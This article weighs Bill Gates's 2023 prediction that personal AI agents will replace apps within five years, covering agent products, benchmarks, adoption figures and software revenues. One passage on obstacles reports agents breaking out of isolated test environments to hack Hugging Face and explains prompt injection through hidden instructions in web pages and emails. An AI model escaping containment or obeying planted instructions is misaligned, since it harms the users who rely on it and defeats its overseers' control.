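# Bill Gates's 2023 prediction that personal AI agents will replace apps within five years

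## What Gates predicted in November 2023

In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that within five years people would no longer need a separate app for each thing they do on a computer. They would tell one AI assistant what they wanted, in ordinary words, and the assistant would do it. He made the prediction near the start of a blog essay, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, which he posted on 9 November 2023, as DeVon reported for CNBC in *Bill Gates says today's software is still 'pretty dumb'*. The five years therefore end on 9 November 2028.

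An app here is any program or website that a person opens to do one kind of task, such as a word processor, a map or a shop. A platform is the technology on which developers build apps and services. Gates's examples are Windows, Android and iOS, the systems that run most PCs and phones. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that read and write ordinary language, made the prediction plausible in 2023. ChatGPT, the assistant that made them famous, was almost a year old when Gates wrote.

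### Bots and agents

Gates called the assistant he had in mind an agent, and he classed most of the AI tools of 2023 as bots. By his definition, a bot works inside one app, steps in when the user types a particular word or asks for help, and forgets the user between sessions, so it never learns anyone's preferences. His example was Clippy, the animated paperclip that his own company, Microsoft, put into its Office programs and later dropped. Gates conceded that people still joke about Clippy. Critics had pointed out that users turned down digital helpers of this kind before. He answered that Clippy was a bot and that agents would be "dramatically better".

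He used the planning of a trip to show the difference. A travel bot finds hotels within a budget. An agent would already know when its user is going to travel, and whether that person likes to go back to the same place or try a new one, and it would suggest destinations on that basis. If asked, it would also book tables at the kind of restaurant the user enjoys. Gates's description yields four marks that anyone can check in a product:

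- It takes requests in everyday language.
- It acts across apps.
- It remembers what its user does and learns from it.
- It makes suggestions before the user asks.

Gates describes agents as making suggestions based on what they have learned about the user. Clippy also offered help without being asked, but a canned offer triggered by a typed word does not meet this description.

### The claims and their dates

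Gates made about ten separate predictions in the essay, and he attached the five-year date to two of them.

| Claim | Date Gates gave | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| People "won't have to use different apps for different tasks"; they will tell the device what they want | Five years | Flatly |
| The software will respond personally, from a rich understanding of the user's life | Five years | Depends on how much the user chooses to share |
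| Anyone online can have an AI personal assistant far beyond the technology of 2023 | "In the near future" | Flatly |
| Agents will be the next platform | None | Flatly |
| People will create new apps by describing them to an agent, which writes and publishes them | None | Flatly |
| Agents will replace search sites, many shopping sites, word processors, spreadsheets and other productivity apps | None | Flatly |
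| Search advertising, social networking with advertising, shopping and productivity software will become one business | None | Flatly |
| No single company will dominate agents | None | "I don't think" |
| Users will pay for most agents, and competition will make them very inexpensive | None | "I think", for the paying |
| Health agents will help patients and health workers | None, but slower than other agents | People will need to see evidence of benefit |

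Gates tied the date to apps even more directly in the newsletter that accompanied the essay. Heiskanen (2024), who received it, quotes the opening, in which Gates names six tasks that people will simply ask their device to do "five years from now": drafting a document, making a spreadsheet, scheduling a meeting, analysing data, sending an email and buying movie tickets. These tasks are ordinary enough that almost anyone could test all six in an afternoon.

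Reporters tended to apply the five-year date to Gates's other predictions too. The headline on the Fortune article by Taylor (2023), *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, put the assistants inside the five years as well, and changed a claim that anyone online could have one into a claim that everyone would. Gates gave some support for the shorter timeline when he closed the essay by writing that agents would "utterly change how we live our lives" in "the next few years". But he also wrote that agents would "eventually" operate on their own, outside word processors and spreadsheets, without saying when. He set no date for the decline of search sites, so he will not have missed a deadline if they are still thriving in November 2028.

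Gates also qualified the prediction. He wrote that software would not replace teachers, that users would "always make the final decisions", and that several problems, including privacy and cost, had to be solved before the tools of 2023 could become the agents he described. His "one business" claim was about industries merging, and he immediately added that no single company would dominate the result.

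### A weaker and a stronger reading

"Won't have to" is a modest phrase. On the weaker reading of the prediction, people no longer have to open separate apps, though agents may still use apps to do the work. On the stronger reading, agents replace apps and the businesses that sell them.

The essay supports both readings. Three points favour the weaker one. Gates wrote that agents work across applications, which implies that applications still exist. He imagined an agent that builds a new app and publishes it to an online store, and such a store makes sense only if people still use apps. He also defined a platform as something that apps run on. However, his unqualified statement that agents will "replace word processors, spreadsheets, and other productivity apps" supports the stronger reading.

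Some commentators read Gates as predicting the end of apps within five years. Bennun (2023), in *Bill Gates Imagines Agents as the Human-Computer Interface*, wrote that Gates expected the idea of an app to seem as outdated as a rotary phone dial by then, and a columnist at MediaPost wrote much the same. Gates set no date for the end of apps. He did mention a rotary phone, but he was comparing Clippy to agents, which he thought had as much in common as a rotary phone and a mobile.

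Gates gave no test for either reading, so the two that follow are this reference's own.

The weaker reading comes true if, by 9 November 2028, an ordinary person can get an assistant that does all six of the newsletter's tasks on request, without the person opening a word processor, calendar or ticket site. The assistant would have to work with the services its user already has, including those from different companies, and reliably enough that the user rarely has to redo the job in an app. A demonstration or a product only for programmers would not count. Mass adoption is not required, because Gates wrote about what people would have to do, and people often keep habits they could drop. An assistant that passed would take everyday language and act across apps, but to be an agent in Gates's full sense it would also have to remember its user and make suggestions unasked.

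The stronger reading would be correct only if, by the deadline, most people who would once have used a search site, shopping site, word processor or spreadsheet were using an agent instead, and the companies behind those products were losing customers and revenue to agents. A fall in those companies' share prices would not be enough, because share prices reflect investors' expectations. Adding an assistant to an app would not count either, because the app and its seller would both remain. If a company turned its own word processor into an agent, as Microsoft might, the app would disappear but the business would survive, so only half of the stronger reading would have come true.

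Gates has neither said that his prediction came true nor withdrawn it. In August 2026, nearly three years into the five-year period, he published a long warning about AI, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). He told GeekWire that month that "we will get to a point" where people go to a personal agent instead of buying things themselves or going to "those applications", but he gave no date.

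### Where the idea came from

Gates had been describing software like this for forty years. TechRadar has traced the idea to 1983, when the magazine InfoWorld reported on the "softer software" that he and his Microsoft colleague Charles Simonyi wanted to build. Such a program might learn that a user who asks for double spacing always wants a justified right margin too.

Gates used the word "agent" in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*. In a passage from pages 83 and 84, quoted in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he describes an agent as a kind of filter that has a personality and "seems to show initiative". It would remember its user's past activities, find patterns in them and make suggestions, becoming more useful over months, as a human assistant does. In another passage in the database, the user can talk to the agent "in one form or another". Gates also expected the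 agent to build a profile of its user's tastes from reading and shopping, and he foresaw a good deal of "controversy and negotiation" over who could see that profile.

The 1995 passages already described an agent that used language, remembered things and made unprompted suggestions. Its job was to help people find information, and it mostly did not act across apps. The agent Gates described in 2023 also books tables and places orders, and he predicted it would arrive within five years.

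Gates described the commercial side of the prediction on 22 May 2023, when Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on stage in San Francisco. Goldman Sachs, which co-hosted the event, published his remarks. Gates said that whoever wins the race for the personal agent will collect profits now spread across several industries, because "you'll never go to a search site again", or to a productivity tool, or to Amazon. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates says the winner of the A.I. race*, reported this the next day as the end for Amazon. These remarks are the boldest version of the stronger reading, and Gates again gave no date.

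In May 2023, Gates saw room for many AI companies but expected "one company" to create the personal agent, according to *Bill Gates says generative A.I. will free us* (Lev-Ram and Gordon, 2023), a newsletter by two Fortune journalists, one of whom was in the audience. In November, he wrote that he did not think any single company would dominate the agents business, but he did not explain why his view had changed. The change has more bearing on which companies would make money if agents replaced apps than on whether apps will survive.

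### His money and his record

A day after the essay appeared, VentureBeat pointed out that Gates had not mentioned his investment in Inflection AI, a startup whose chatbot, Pi, was an early attempt at a personal AI. He had joined Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a $1.3 billion investment in the company in June 2023, and had praised it at the San Francisco event the month before. The essay does disclose his stake in Likewise, a service that recommends films and books, which makes the omission of Inflection odder. Taylor noted that Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running Inflection, had made the same five-year forecast in September 2023.

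His stake in Microsoft is much larger and harder to determine. Liverance (2026), in *Bill Gates Parted With Most of His Microsoft Shares*, puts it at 1.1 billion shares in 2004 and 298 million in 2014. Microsoft listed 102,992,934 in October 2019, or 1.34% of the company, but there is no public count after Gates left the board the next year. Oninvest, citing a 2026 Barron's report, gives 103 million shares worth $43 billion, but the share count looks very much like the 2019 figure carried forward. The trust that funds his foundation has sold all its Microsoft shares. GeekWire reports that the selling began in the last quarter of 2023, the same quarter as the essay. In August 2026 Gates acknowledged that he still has deep financial ties to the technology industry and said the profits would go to his foundation, according to the AFP report *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval*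 (2026), on TechCentral.ie.

Gates's stake in Inflection is a clear reason to discount his enthusiasm a little. His Microsoft shares are a weaker reason than they seem, because he was predicting a successor to Windows and the replacement of word processors and spreadsheets, which Microsoft sells, even though the company stood to gain from agents through its Copilot assistants.

Gates's record as a forecaster is mixed. GeekWire (2025) revisited *The Road Ahead* after thirty years and found its broad vision "essentially on the mark". His best prediction was the "wallet PC", a pocket computer with messages, maps, a camera and payment cards, which he described a dozen years before the iPhone, although Apple and Google ended up with the market. His worst miss was the internet, which the 1995 edition barely mentioned even though the book was about the networked future. Gates and his co-author added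 20,000 words to the paperback a year later to correct this.

Gates's mistakes about AI itself have mostly been underestimates. In 1995 he wrote that programs able to recreate some elements of human intelligence were unlikely in his lifetime. Before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, he told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Nadella would "burn this billion dollars", by Nadella's account in Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported in *Bill Gates says AI agents will send a "shock wave"* that, around the time of the agents essay, Gates expected no big leap from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to GPT-5. In August 2026 he told GeekWire that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had shocked him.

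When Gates was wrong about people, by contrast, he overestimated how readily they would adopt new technology. In 1995 he thought that even those who found a "humanized" computer creepy would come to like it once they had tried one, but many users disliked Clippy, the assistant Microsoft later released. GeekWire likewise found that most of the book's wrong guesses concerned human behaviour, such as the idea that people would check online which vending machine had their favourite soda. This record makes the weaker reading, which depends mainly on what the software can do, more plausible than the stronger one, which also requires people to give up the apps they know.

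## Whether today's assistants are agents in Gates's sense

By December 2026, an adult could pay $20 a month for an assistant with all four features of an agent in Gates's definition. OpenAI's dots, which come with its ChatGPT Plus subscription, take requests in everyday language, act across apps, remember their user and make suggestions without being asked. Meta's Muse does much of this for free. Agents as Gates defined them therefore exist, and they arrived about three years into his five-year forecast. It is less clear how far people can rely on them. Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, liked both products but would not quite trust Muse to complete a hotel booking.

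### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with an ordinary program that carries out what the model writes. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Savannah for two nights at under $150 a night.

1. The program sends the model the request, some notes about the user, and a list of the tools it may use, such as a calendar search and a web browser.
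2. The model picks one action, perhaps looking up the travel dates in the calendar.
3. The program carries out that action and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model reads everything so far and picks the next action, such as opening a hotel site and entering the dates.
5. The loop repeats until the model judges the job finished or reaches something that needs the user's approval.

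An agent can act through connectors or through computer use. A connector, which OpenAI calls a plugin, lets an agent read from an app or act in it without using the app's screen. In computer use, the agent operates the screen as a person would. The program sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a click or some typing. A connector is usually faster and less prone to error, because the agent receives a calendar entry, for example, directly instead of having to find it in a picture. But somebody has to build each connector, whereas computer use works in principle on any website. Many agents use both. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent had a visual browser, a text-only browser for simpler lookups, a command line and connectors to services such as Gmail. The Decoder reported that the model was supposed to choose among them.

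An assistant "gets to know" someone by saving notes about them, and the model does not change. When a new task begins, the software searches the notes and adds the relevant ones it finds to the text that the model reads. If the search misses a note that the user hates early flights, the agent can still book an early flight.

Long tasks are hard because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605). At 99.9% a step, the figure is 95%. These figures are too low for current agents, which often notice and correct mistakes, but they help to explain how modest improvements in the models could turn agents from a curiosity into something people use.

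### From custom GPTs to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up by describing what they wanted, in the same week as Gates's essay. Gates called them a glimpse of a future in which people who cannot program make their own assistants. Custom GPTs responded to everyday language, the first of his marks of an agent, but they acted only when asked and kept no information about users between chats, so by his definition they were bots. OpenAI began adding memory, the third mark, to ChatGPT in February 2024.

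In 2024, two startups released devices meant to meet the second criterion, acting across apps. Humane sold a $699 pin worn on clothing, and Rabbit sold a $199 handheld. Reviewers found both slow and unreliable, and Rabbit's device worked with only a handful of services at launch. Humane sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025 and shut down its pins.

Computer use got further. Anthropic released an early version to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, offered first to US Pro subscribers. OpenAI stressed that Operator could act on websites without custom integrations, but it worked only in a web browser, as VentureBeat pointed out. In July 2025 OpenAI combined it with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which had its own computer. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which OpenAI has since labelled outdated, included a sample request to plan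 a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

ChatGPT Work came next, in July 2026. It can spend hours on a long assignment across a user's apps and files, and since August it has been able to act on websites where the user is signed in. It had three of the four marks, but it started work only when someone gave it a task.

Hobbyists already had the fourth through OpenClaw, a free program that became popular early in 2026 and let people who were willing to set it up run an always-on agent on their own machines. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, the product designer Polat (2026) argued that nothing in Muse was fundamentally new, and that a person could have built the same thing six months earlier "with a bit of tinkering". Polat thought Meta's achievement was to package the parts so that an average consumer would want them. Gates's prediction was about ordinary people, so the packaging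 matters more here than whether the technology was new.

### Dots

OpenAI announced its AI agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer and browser, so it keeps working after the user closes ChatGPT. Users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams without repeating what they have already told it. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about them and learns how they like to work.

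The main feature a dot adds over ChatGPT Work is monitoring in the background. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

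OpenAI limits what a dot may do alone. When it starts research unasked, it uses read-only tools. Users can watch the dot work, pause it, and write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it. Only the user can do some tasks, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

At first a personal dot required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. With permission, a dot can now fill in logins saved in a password manager. In the United States it can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, though the user still approves every purchase.

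On paper, OpenAI's products cover the six tasks in Gates's newsletter. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings among a dot's jobs, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, adds sending emails and making purchases, which should include cinema tickets. OpenAI's examples include pulling together data for a presentation. The company also launched apps for documents and spreadsheets inside ChatGPT at the same event, according to Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*. Listed features may not always work in practice. Dots stumbled in a live demonstration at launch, as The American Bazaar reported in *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

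Early users' complaints have mostly been milder. Radochia, who tested a dot when it still cost $100 a month, objected mainly to the price. He also wanted a separate app with its own home-screen shortcut, even though the product is supposed to make apps unnecessary. Hoeijmakers (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Dots* that he read OpenAI's email several times and struggled to see what was new, since he already had AI connected to his documents and calendar. After a few days he decided that the difference was giving the software a continuing responsibility, such as watching for unpaid invoices, rather than the single tasks he had given it before.

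### Muse and the other rivals

Wright (2026) noted in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* that Meta released Muse about three weeks before OpenAI's dots, and that Muse quickly climbed the App Store charts. Anyone with a Facebook or Instagram account can start using it almost at once, in a chat window that looks like Messenger. Radochia had Muse search eBay for old computers and scan his inbox for things he had missed, and it caught several. It also reminded him of coming events and suggested useful ways to prepare. He never used more than half of his free weekly allowance. His dot did the eBay and email jobs just as well, and he found it more versatile because it could draw on his other ChatGPT projects, but he stayed with Muse.

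Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have been adding personal agent features to products people already had. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that is included with Prime membership. Alexa+ remembers household preferences and can book tables and rides through partner companies. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant memory and the ability to make bookings on some websites in April 2025. In January 2026, Google let its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and search history. That month it also gave paying US subscribers an agent in its Chrome browser that carries out tasks on websites and pauses before a purchase. Apple promised in June 2024 that its assistant, Siri, would use personal information and act across apps, but postponed the feature in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple announced that Google's models would help power the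 new Siri.

These four companies control the phone, the browser, the speaker or the office software, so their agents need fewer permissions from anyone else. In the launches described here, though, unprompted help was a side feature. Meta and OpenAI have made it the main feature, so Muse and dots are closest to what Gates described.

### Gates's trip, planned by a dot

Gates's agent would know its user's travel dates and tastes. A dot can find the dates in a connected calendar. For tastes, it relies on what ChatGPT has learned from earlier conversations and what it finds in connected apps, so it may make a good suggestion to a long-standing user but will probably have to ask or guess with a new one.

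Radochia tested route and hotel planning with a drive to Florida. His dot did "a decent job" of finding a route and sensible hotels, and Muse did "an excellent job" of choosing hotels within his budget and planning stops along the way. Both already did a little more than Gates's travel bot.

The user has to step back in at the booking stage. A dot can sign in to a hotel's website with a saved password and, in the United States, pay once the user approves. This approval does not count against the prediction, because Gates wrote that users would always make the final decisions. Radochia, however, let Muse take him only as far as the hotels' reservation pages because he did not trust it to go further, though it might well have managed the booking. A user who finishes the booking on the hotel's own site is still opening a separate website for a separate task, which Gates said people would no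 longer have to do.

Booking restaurant tables, the last part of Gates's example, should be easier, since most are free to reserve. But the agent has to pick restaurants its user would enjoy, and on a road trip most of them will be in towns where the user has never eaten.

### How reliable agents are

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed 12%. The model behind Operator reached 38% in January 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version of the test, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Agents can therefore operate ordinary software about as well as the people in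 the original study, who were computer science students unfamiliar with some of the programs.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a much harder test, made up of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the company's launch announcement, which also gives a score of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots when they launched.

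Freelance projects are an imperfect proxy for errands and can make agents look either worse or better at errands than they are. Designing a building is far harder than booking a table, so an agent that fails most of the projects may still be fine at errands. But a freelance brief spells out what the client wants, while people leave much of an errand unsaid, such as which hotels they would rather avoid. Errands also involve live websites and real money. A client can reject a bad video, but a user loses money on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is good evidence that agents are improving fast, but we can't infer much from it about how often one will get a dinner reservation right.

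OpenAI's LifeVal, introduced in November 2026, is a more relevant test. Forlini describes it as measuring agents on tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. The result OpenAI gave reporters in December was that its GPT-6.2 Sol model does the harder everyday tasks for about one-seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs. A company's test of its own product also deserves some caution, and independent results on such errands would be more useful than any of the scores above.

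### The obstacles Gates named

The first obstacle Gates listed was storing personal knowledge. He thought agents would need a new type of database to capture a person's interests and relationships. Companies have instead used simpler tools, such as saved notes, a search over them, and direct access to the user's inbox and calendar, which work well enough to be useful. Hoeijmakers worries that this approach also makes an agent hard to leave, because users can move their documents and contacts to a rival but may not be able to move the assistant's accumulated understanding of their lives.

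Gates also wanted a common protocol that would let agents talk to each other. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to build connectors, in November 2024, and Google published Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, in April 2025. Everyday products lag behind. In Gates's example, two old college roommates' agents find a time for them to meet, but Hoeijmakers notes that dots do not yet coordinate with one another in this way. OpenAI's nearest plan relies on email, an older common protocol. Each dot would have its own address, so a user could copy the dot on emails about scheduling.

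Gates expected earbuds to be the first big breakthrough in how people interact with agents, but that has not happened so far. People mostly type to agents on the phones and computers they already own. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, explains that users can also speak to a dot in a voice call. Ordinary earbuds would be enough for that. Little in the prediction depends on new devices, because people can stop opening separate apps without buying anything.

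Prices for users have fallen quickly. The cheapest personal dot went from $100 a month to $20 in about two months, and Muse is free where Meta offers it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots had started on the Pro plan partly because they need so much computing power. OpenAI says more efficient models made the wider release possible, and it now sends many of a dot's tasks to cheaper models. Some of today's low price may be a subsidy, since it is unclear whether $20 a month covers the cost of running a dot. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and in November Fortune reported that Elon Musk had called the cost of his own company's rival agents, Grok Bots, unsustainably high.

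False answers are less of a problem when an agent can look things up, for example by checking the calendar instead of guessing the date. But an agent also acts on its mistakes, so an error can now lead to a wrong order as well as a wrong answer. Users can catch some of these errors if they have to approve payments and read what they are approving.

Gates did not want agents "to be able to do things they're not supposed to", and this has become a real problem. Wright recounts how OpenAI agents broke out of isolated test environments in 2026, got onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were being tested without a consumer product's restrictions, but the incident shows why the restrictions exist. Outsiders can also misdirect an agent by hiding instructions in the web pages and emails it reads. The model receives both the user's request and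 the page as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user. Developers train models to resist this and limit what an agent can do without approval. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Gates said he worried less about rogue agents than about criminals using agents, and criminals can use hidden instructions to control other people's agents.

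Privacy remains the least settled of the obstacles Gates named. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) points out that Muse and dots can access emails, logins and calendars, and an agent without that access would not be much use. Users choose what to connect, as Gates said they should, but Singh (2026), in *5 AI apps you should use instead of Meta Muse*, thinks Meta's past privacy lapses are reason enough to avoid Muse altogether. Gates also hoped people would pay for most agents, so that companies would have an incentive to serve users rather than advertisers. But Muse, the agent that did most to bring the idea to the public, is free, and Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising.

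## Whether agents are replacing apps and software businesses

So far, agents have changed how some people use apps much more than they have hurt the companies that sell them. Gates's prediction that agents will replace apps has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one needs only an agent that can operate an app for its user. For example, an agent might fill in a household budget in Excel, and Microsoft would keep a customer. The stronger reading needs Excel to fall out of use and Microsoft to lose the income. That could happen if agents added up bank statements with a few lines of their own code instead of using a spreadsheet program, and enough people then stopped paying for Excel.

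### How many people use agents

In July 2026, 10 million people were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's two agents for long tasks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users that month, roughly 100 times as many. The 10 million figure also overstates adoption by ordinary people, because Codex began as a tool for programmers. In June, when Codex had just over 5 million weekly users, developers were still the largest group and knowledge workers made up about 20%, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

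The figures have risen quickly since. The head of Codex announced 20 million weekly users in August, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). At DevDay on 29 September, OpenAI reported more than 35 million users for the two agents together and 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to the Chinese portal Sina in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The agents' user count was thus 2.9% of ChatGPT's. It had grown 3.5-fold in ten weeks, while ChatGPT's had grown by a fifth. Programmers are probably a smaller part of the 35 million than of the 5 million, since ChatGPT Work is meant for non-programmers. The count leaves out rivals' agents and dots, which OpenAI announced the same day, so total use is higher.

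The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) reports a much larger number, but for a broader category. In its survey of 18,152 adults in 23 markets, 16% had, in the past six months, used AI that acts without human intervention. EY's examples include self-driving taxis, which 9% had used, and shopping carts that refill themselves, so someone who had ridden in a robotaxi but never used a software agent would seem to count. EY also gave each market equal weight, so Ireland counts as much as India and the 16% is not an estimate for the world's population.

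Chatbots are far more common than either kind of agent. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49% said they do. About half of those users do so at least daily, and most use chatbots to look things up. When Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, and fewer than 0.5% named agents. Muse and dots might have raised the share naming agents a little since then.

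OpenAI's own staff have gone furthest in adopting agents. Nearly all of them use Codex, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI-led study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, which found lower and more uneven adoption outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every number in the study comes from OpenAI. The employees are hardly typical, but they are interesting as a preview. Codex has largely replaced their use of ChatGPT at work, but this doesn't show whether they use other software, such as spreadsheets, any less.

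### Whether agents still need apps

Much of what agents produce is files for apps. OpenAI found that knowledge workers mainly use Codex to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. A lawyer may no longer open a word processor to draft a contract, but somebody will probably open one to read and correct it. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes OpenAI's pitch that an agent can gather what a worker needs from files and messages scattered across many programs. This is a stronger reason to stop switching between the programs than to stop paying for them.

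Agents have also made apps much easier to create. New releases on Apple's App Store rose by about 80% early in 2026, according to Olson (2026), in *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor*. She attributes the increase to vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI writes the code. This supports much of Gates's claim that people would create apps by asking for them. OpenAI also found office workers building small tools that they once needed engineers for. But the 80% increase includes apps from professionals who now work faster, and it doesn't show how many of the new apps came from people who can't program. Gates also expected the agent to publish the finished app, but Apple still requires a registered developer for each app and reviews it before release.

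Having more apps available doesn't necessarily mean people use them more. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people downloaded about 107 billion apps in 2025, 2.7% fewer than the year before, and spent about $156 billion in them, 21.6% more. Downloads have been falling slowly since 2020, long before consumers had agents, so agents can't be the main cause. Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, estimated that people spent 5.3 trillion hours in apps in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. Part of the growth comes from AI itself, because ChatGPT is a very popular app. All of these figures predate Muse and dots, so they don't reflect any shift those products have caused.

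Olson bases her case that apps are fading on what start-ups are building. Y Combinator, the best-known programme for new technology companies, had 195 start-ups in its last spring batch, and only eight (about 4%) had a mobile app as their main product, compared with around 15% in 2013. But by Olson's own figures, the share had fallen to 8% by 2016 and hovered around 4% between 2019 and 2022, so roughly three quarters of the decline she documents came before ChatGPT. The spring batch doesn't fit her account either, because its share is the same as in 2019 and several times the 0.5% to 1% that she gives as the average for the last three years. Perhaps the spring batch was unusual, or perhaps the two figures count different things.

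Her better evidence is that at least one in six of Y Combinator's new companies builds tools that manage AI models as they carry out tasks, such as a temporary card number that lets an agent order food without seeing the user's bank details. Founders and their backers evidently expect agents to do a lot of buying and paperwork. But they are betting on future profits, and people might keep using their existing apps for years after investors lose interest in new ones.

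Phone makers and their suppliers disagree about how far agents will replace apps. Carl Pei, who runs the phone company Nothing, said in March 2026 that apps are going to disappear. Cristiano Amon, the head of the chipmaker Qualcomm, expects people to ask an assistant for a dinner reservation instead of using separate apps for maps, restaurants, payment and email. But he said "Apps are not dead" in The News International's *AI agents will become the new apps, Qualcomm CEO says* (2026), and he thinks their role will change. His view closely matches the weaker reading of Gates's prediction. Amon also expects agents to move into smart glasses and other wearables, for which Qualcomm wants to sell chips.

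Agents may be able to act on a phone only through apps, as Dominique Siacci (2026) argues in *Agents won't kill apps... on a phone, they can't act without them*. By Siacci's account of Apple's June 2026 developer conference, Siri carries out requests using the phone's installed apps. Each app declares the actions it can perform, and Siri calls the one it needs. Apple has offered developers such a system, App Intents, since 2022, and Google is building an equivalent for Android called AppFunctions. Siacci thinks the design makes sense because an installed app already holds the user's identity, purchases and permissions, while an agent on the web has to get through a login or a form for each. Siacci co-founded GoodBarber, which sells software for making apps, and tells readers to be suspicious for that reason.

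The argument is a good one for assistants that come with the phone, but it doesn't cover dots or Muse. Both run in the cloud and reach a service through a connector or its website, so the user doesn't need the service's app. If a dot books a table through a restaurant service's website, the service gets the booking without the user opening its app.

The effect on the service then depends on who pays it. A service that charges restaurants for each booking loses little when an agent makes the booking, and may even gain some business. One that earns its money by showing advertisements to visitors stands to lose much of its income if most of its visitors are agents. An app can therefore lose its users without its owner losing the business, so sales figures are needed to tell whether the business is being lost too.

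### Software companies' shares and sales

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins for Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal tasks. Investors were alarmed, and shares in software and data companies fell sharply over the next few days. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16% on 3 February alone. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS), the industry's term for programs sold by subscription.

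The fall reflected two worries. The first was that customers might have an agent do the work, or write them a cheap substitute for the program. The second was that companies might get by with fewer employees and so buy fewer licences, since most business software is priced per employee with a login. Olson reports that some start-ups have already dropped that model and charge for each task performed. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits whether or not agents replace software. He called the idea of replacement illogical, because an AI would use existing tools rather than reinvent them.

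Microsoft's sales showed little sign of the damage that investors feared. In the last three months of 2025, its cloud revenue from office software rose 17% among businesses and 29% among consumers. Paid business seats grew by 6%, to more than 450 million. Some of the extra revenue came from higher prices, since Microsoft had raised the price of the consumer subscription in January 2025 when it added Copilot. About 15 million of the business seats, or 3%, also had the paid version of Copilot. Microsoft was therefore charging people more for Word and Excel with an assistant inside, which is close to the opposite of what the stronger reading of Gates's prediction requires. Google doesn't report separate revenue for Workspace, its rival office suite.

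Habits have changed most in search. In Pew's February survey, 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Google's search revenue still grew to $63 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 17% more than a year earlier, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that people were using search more than ever. Google seems to have kept its users by answering their questions on its own page. The websites listed below those answers have done worse. An earlier Pew study tracked the browsing of about 900 Americans in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that had an AI summary and 15% of those without.

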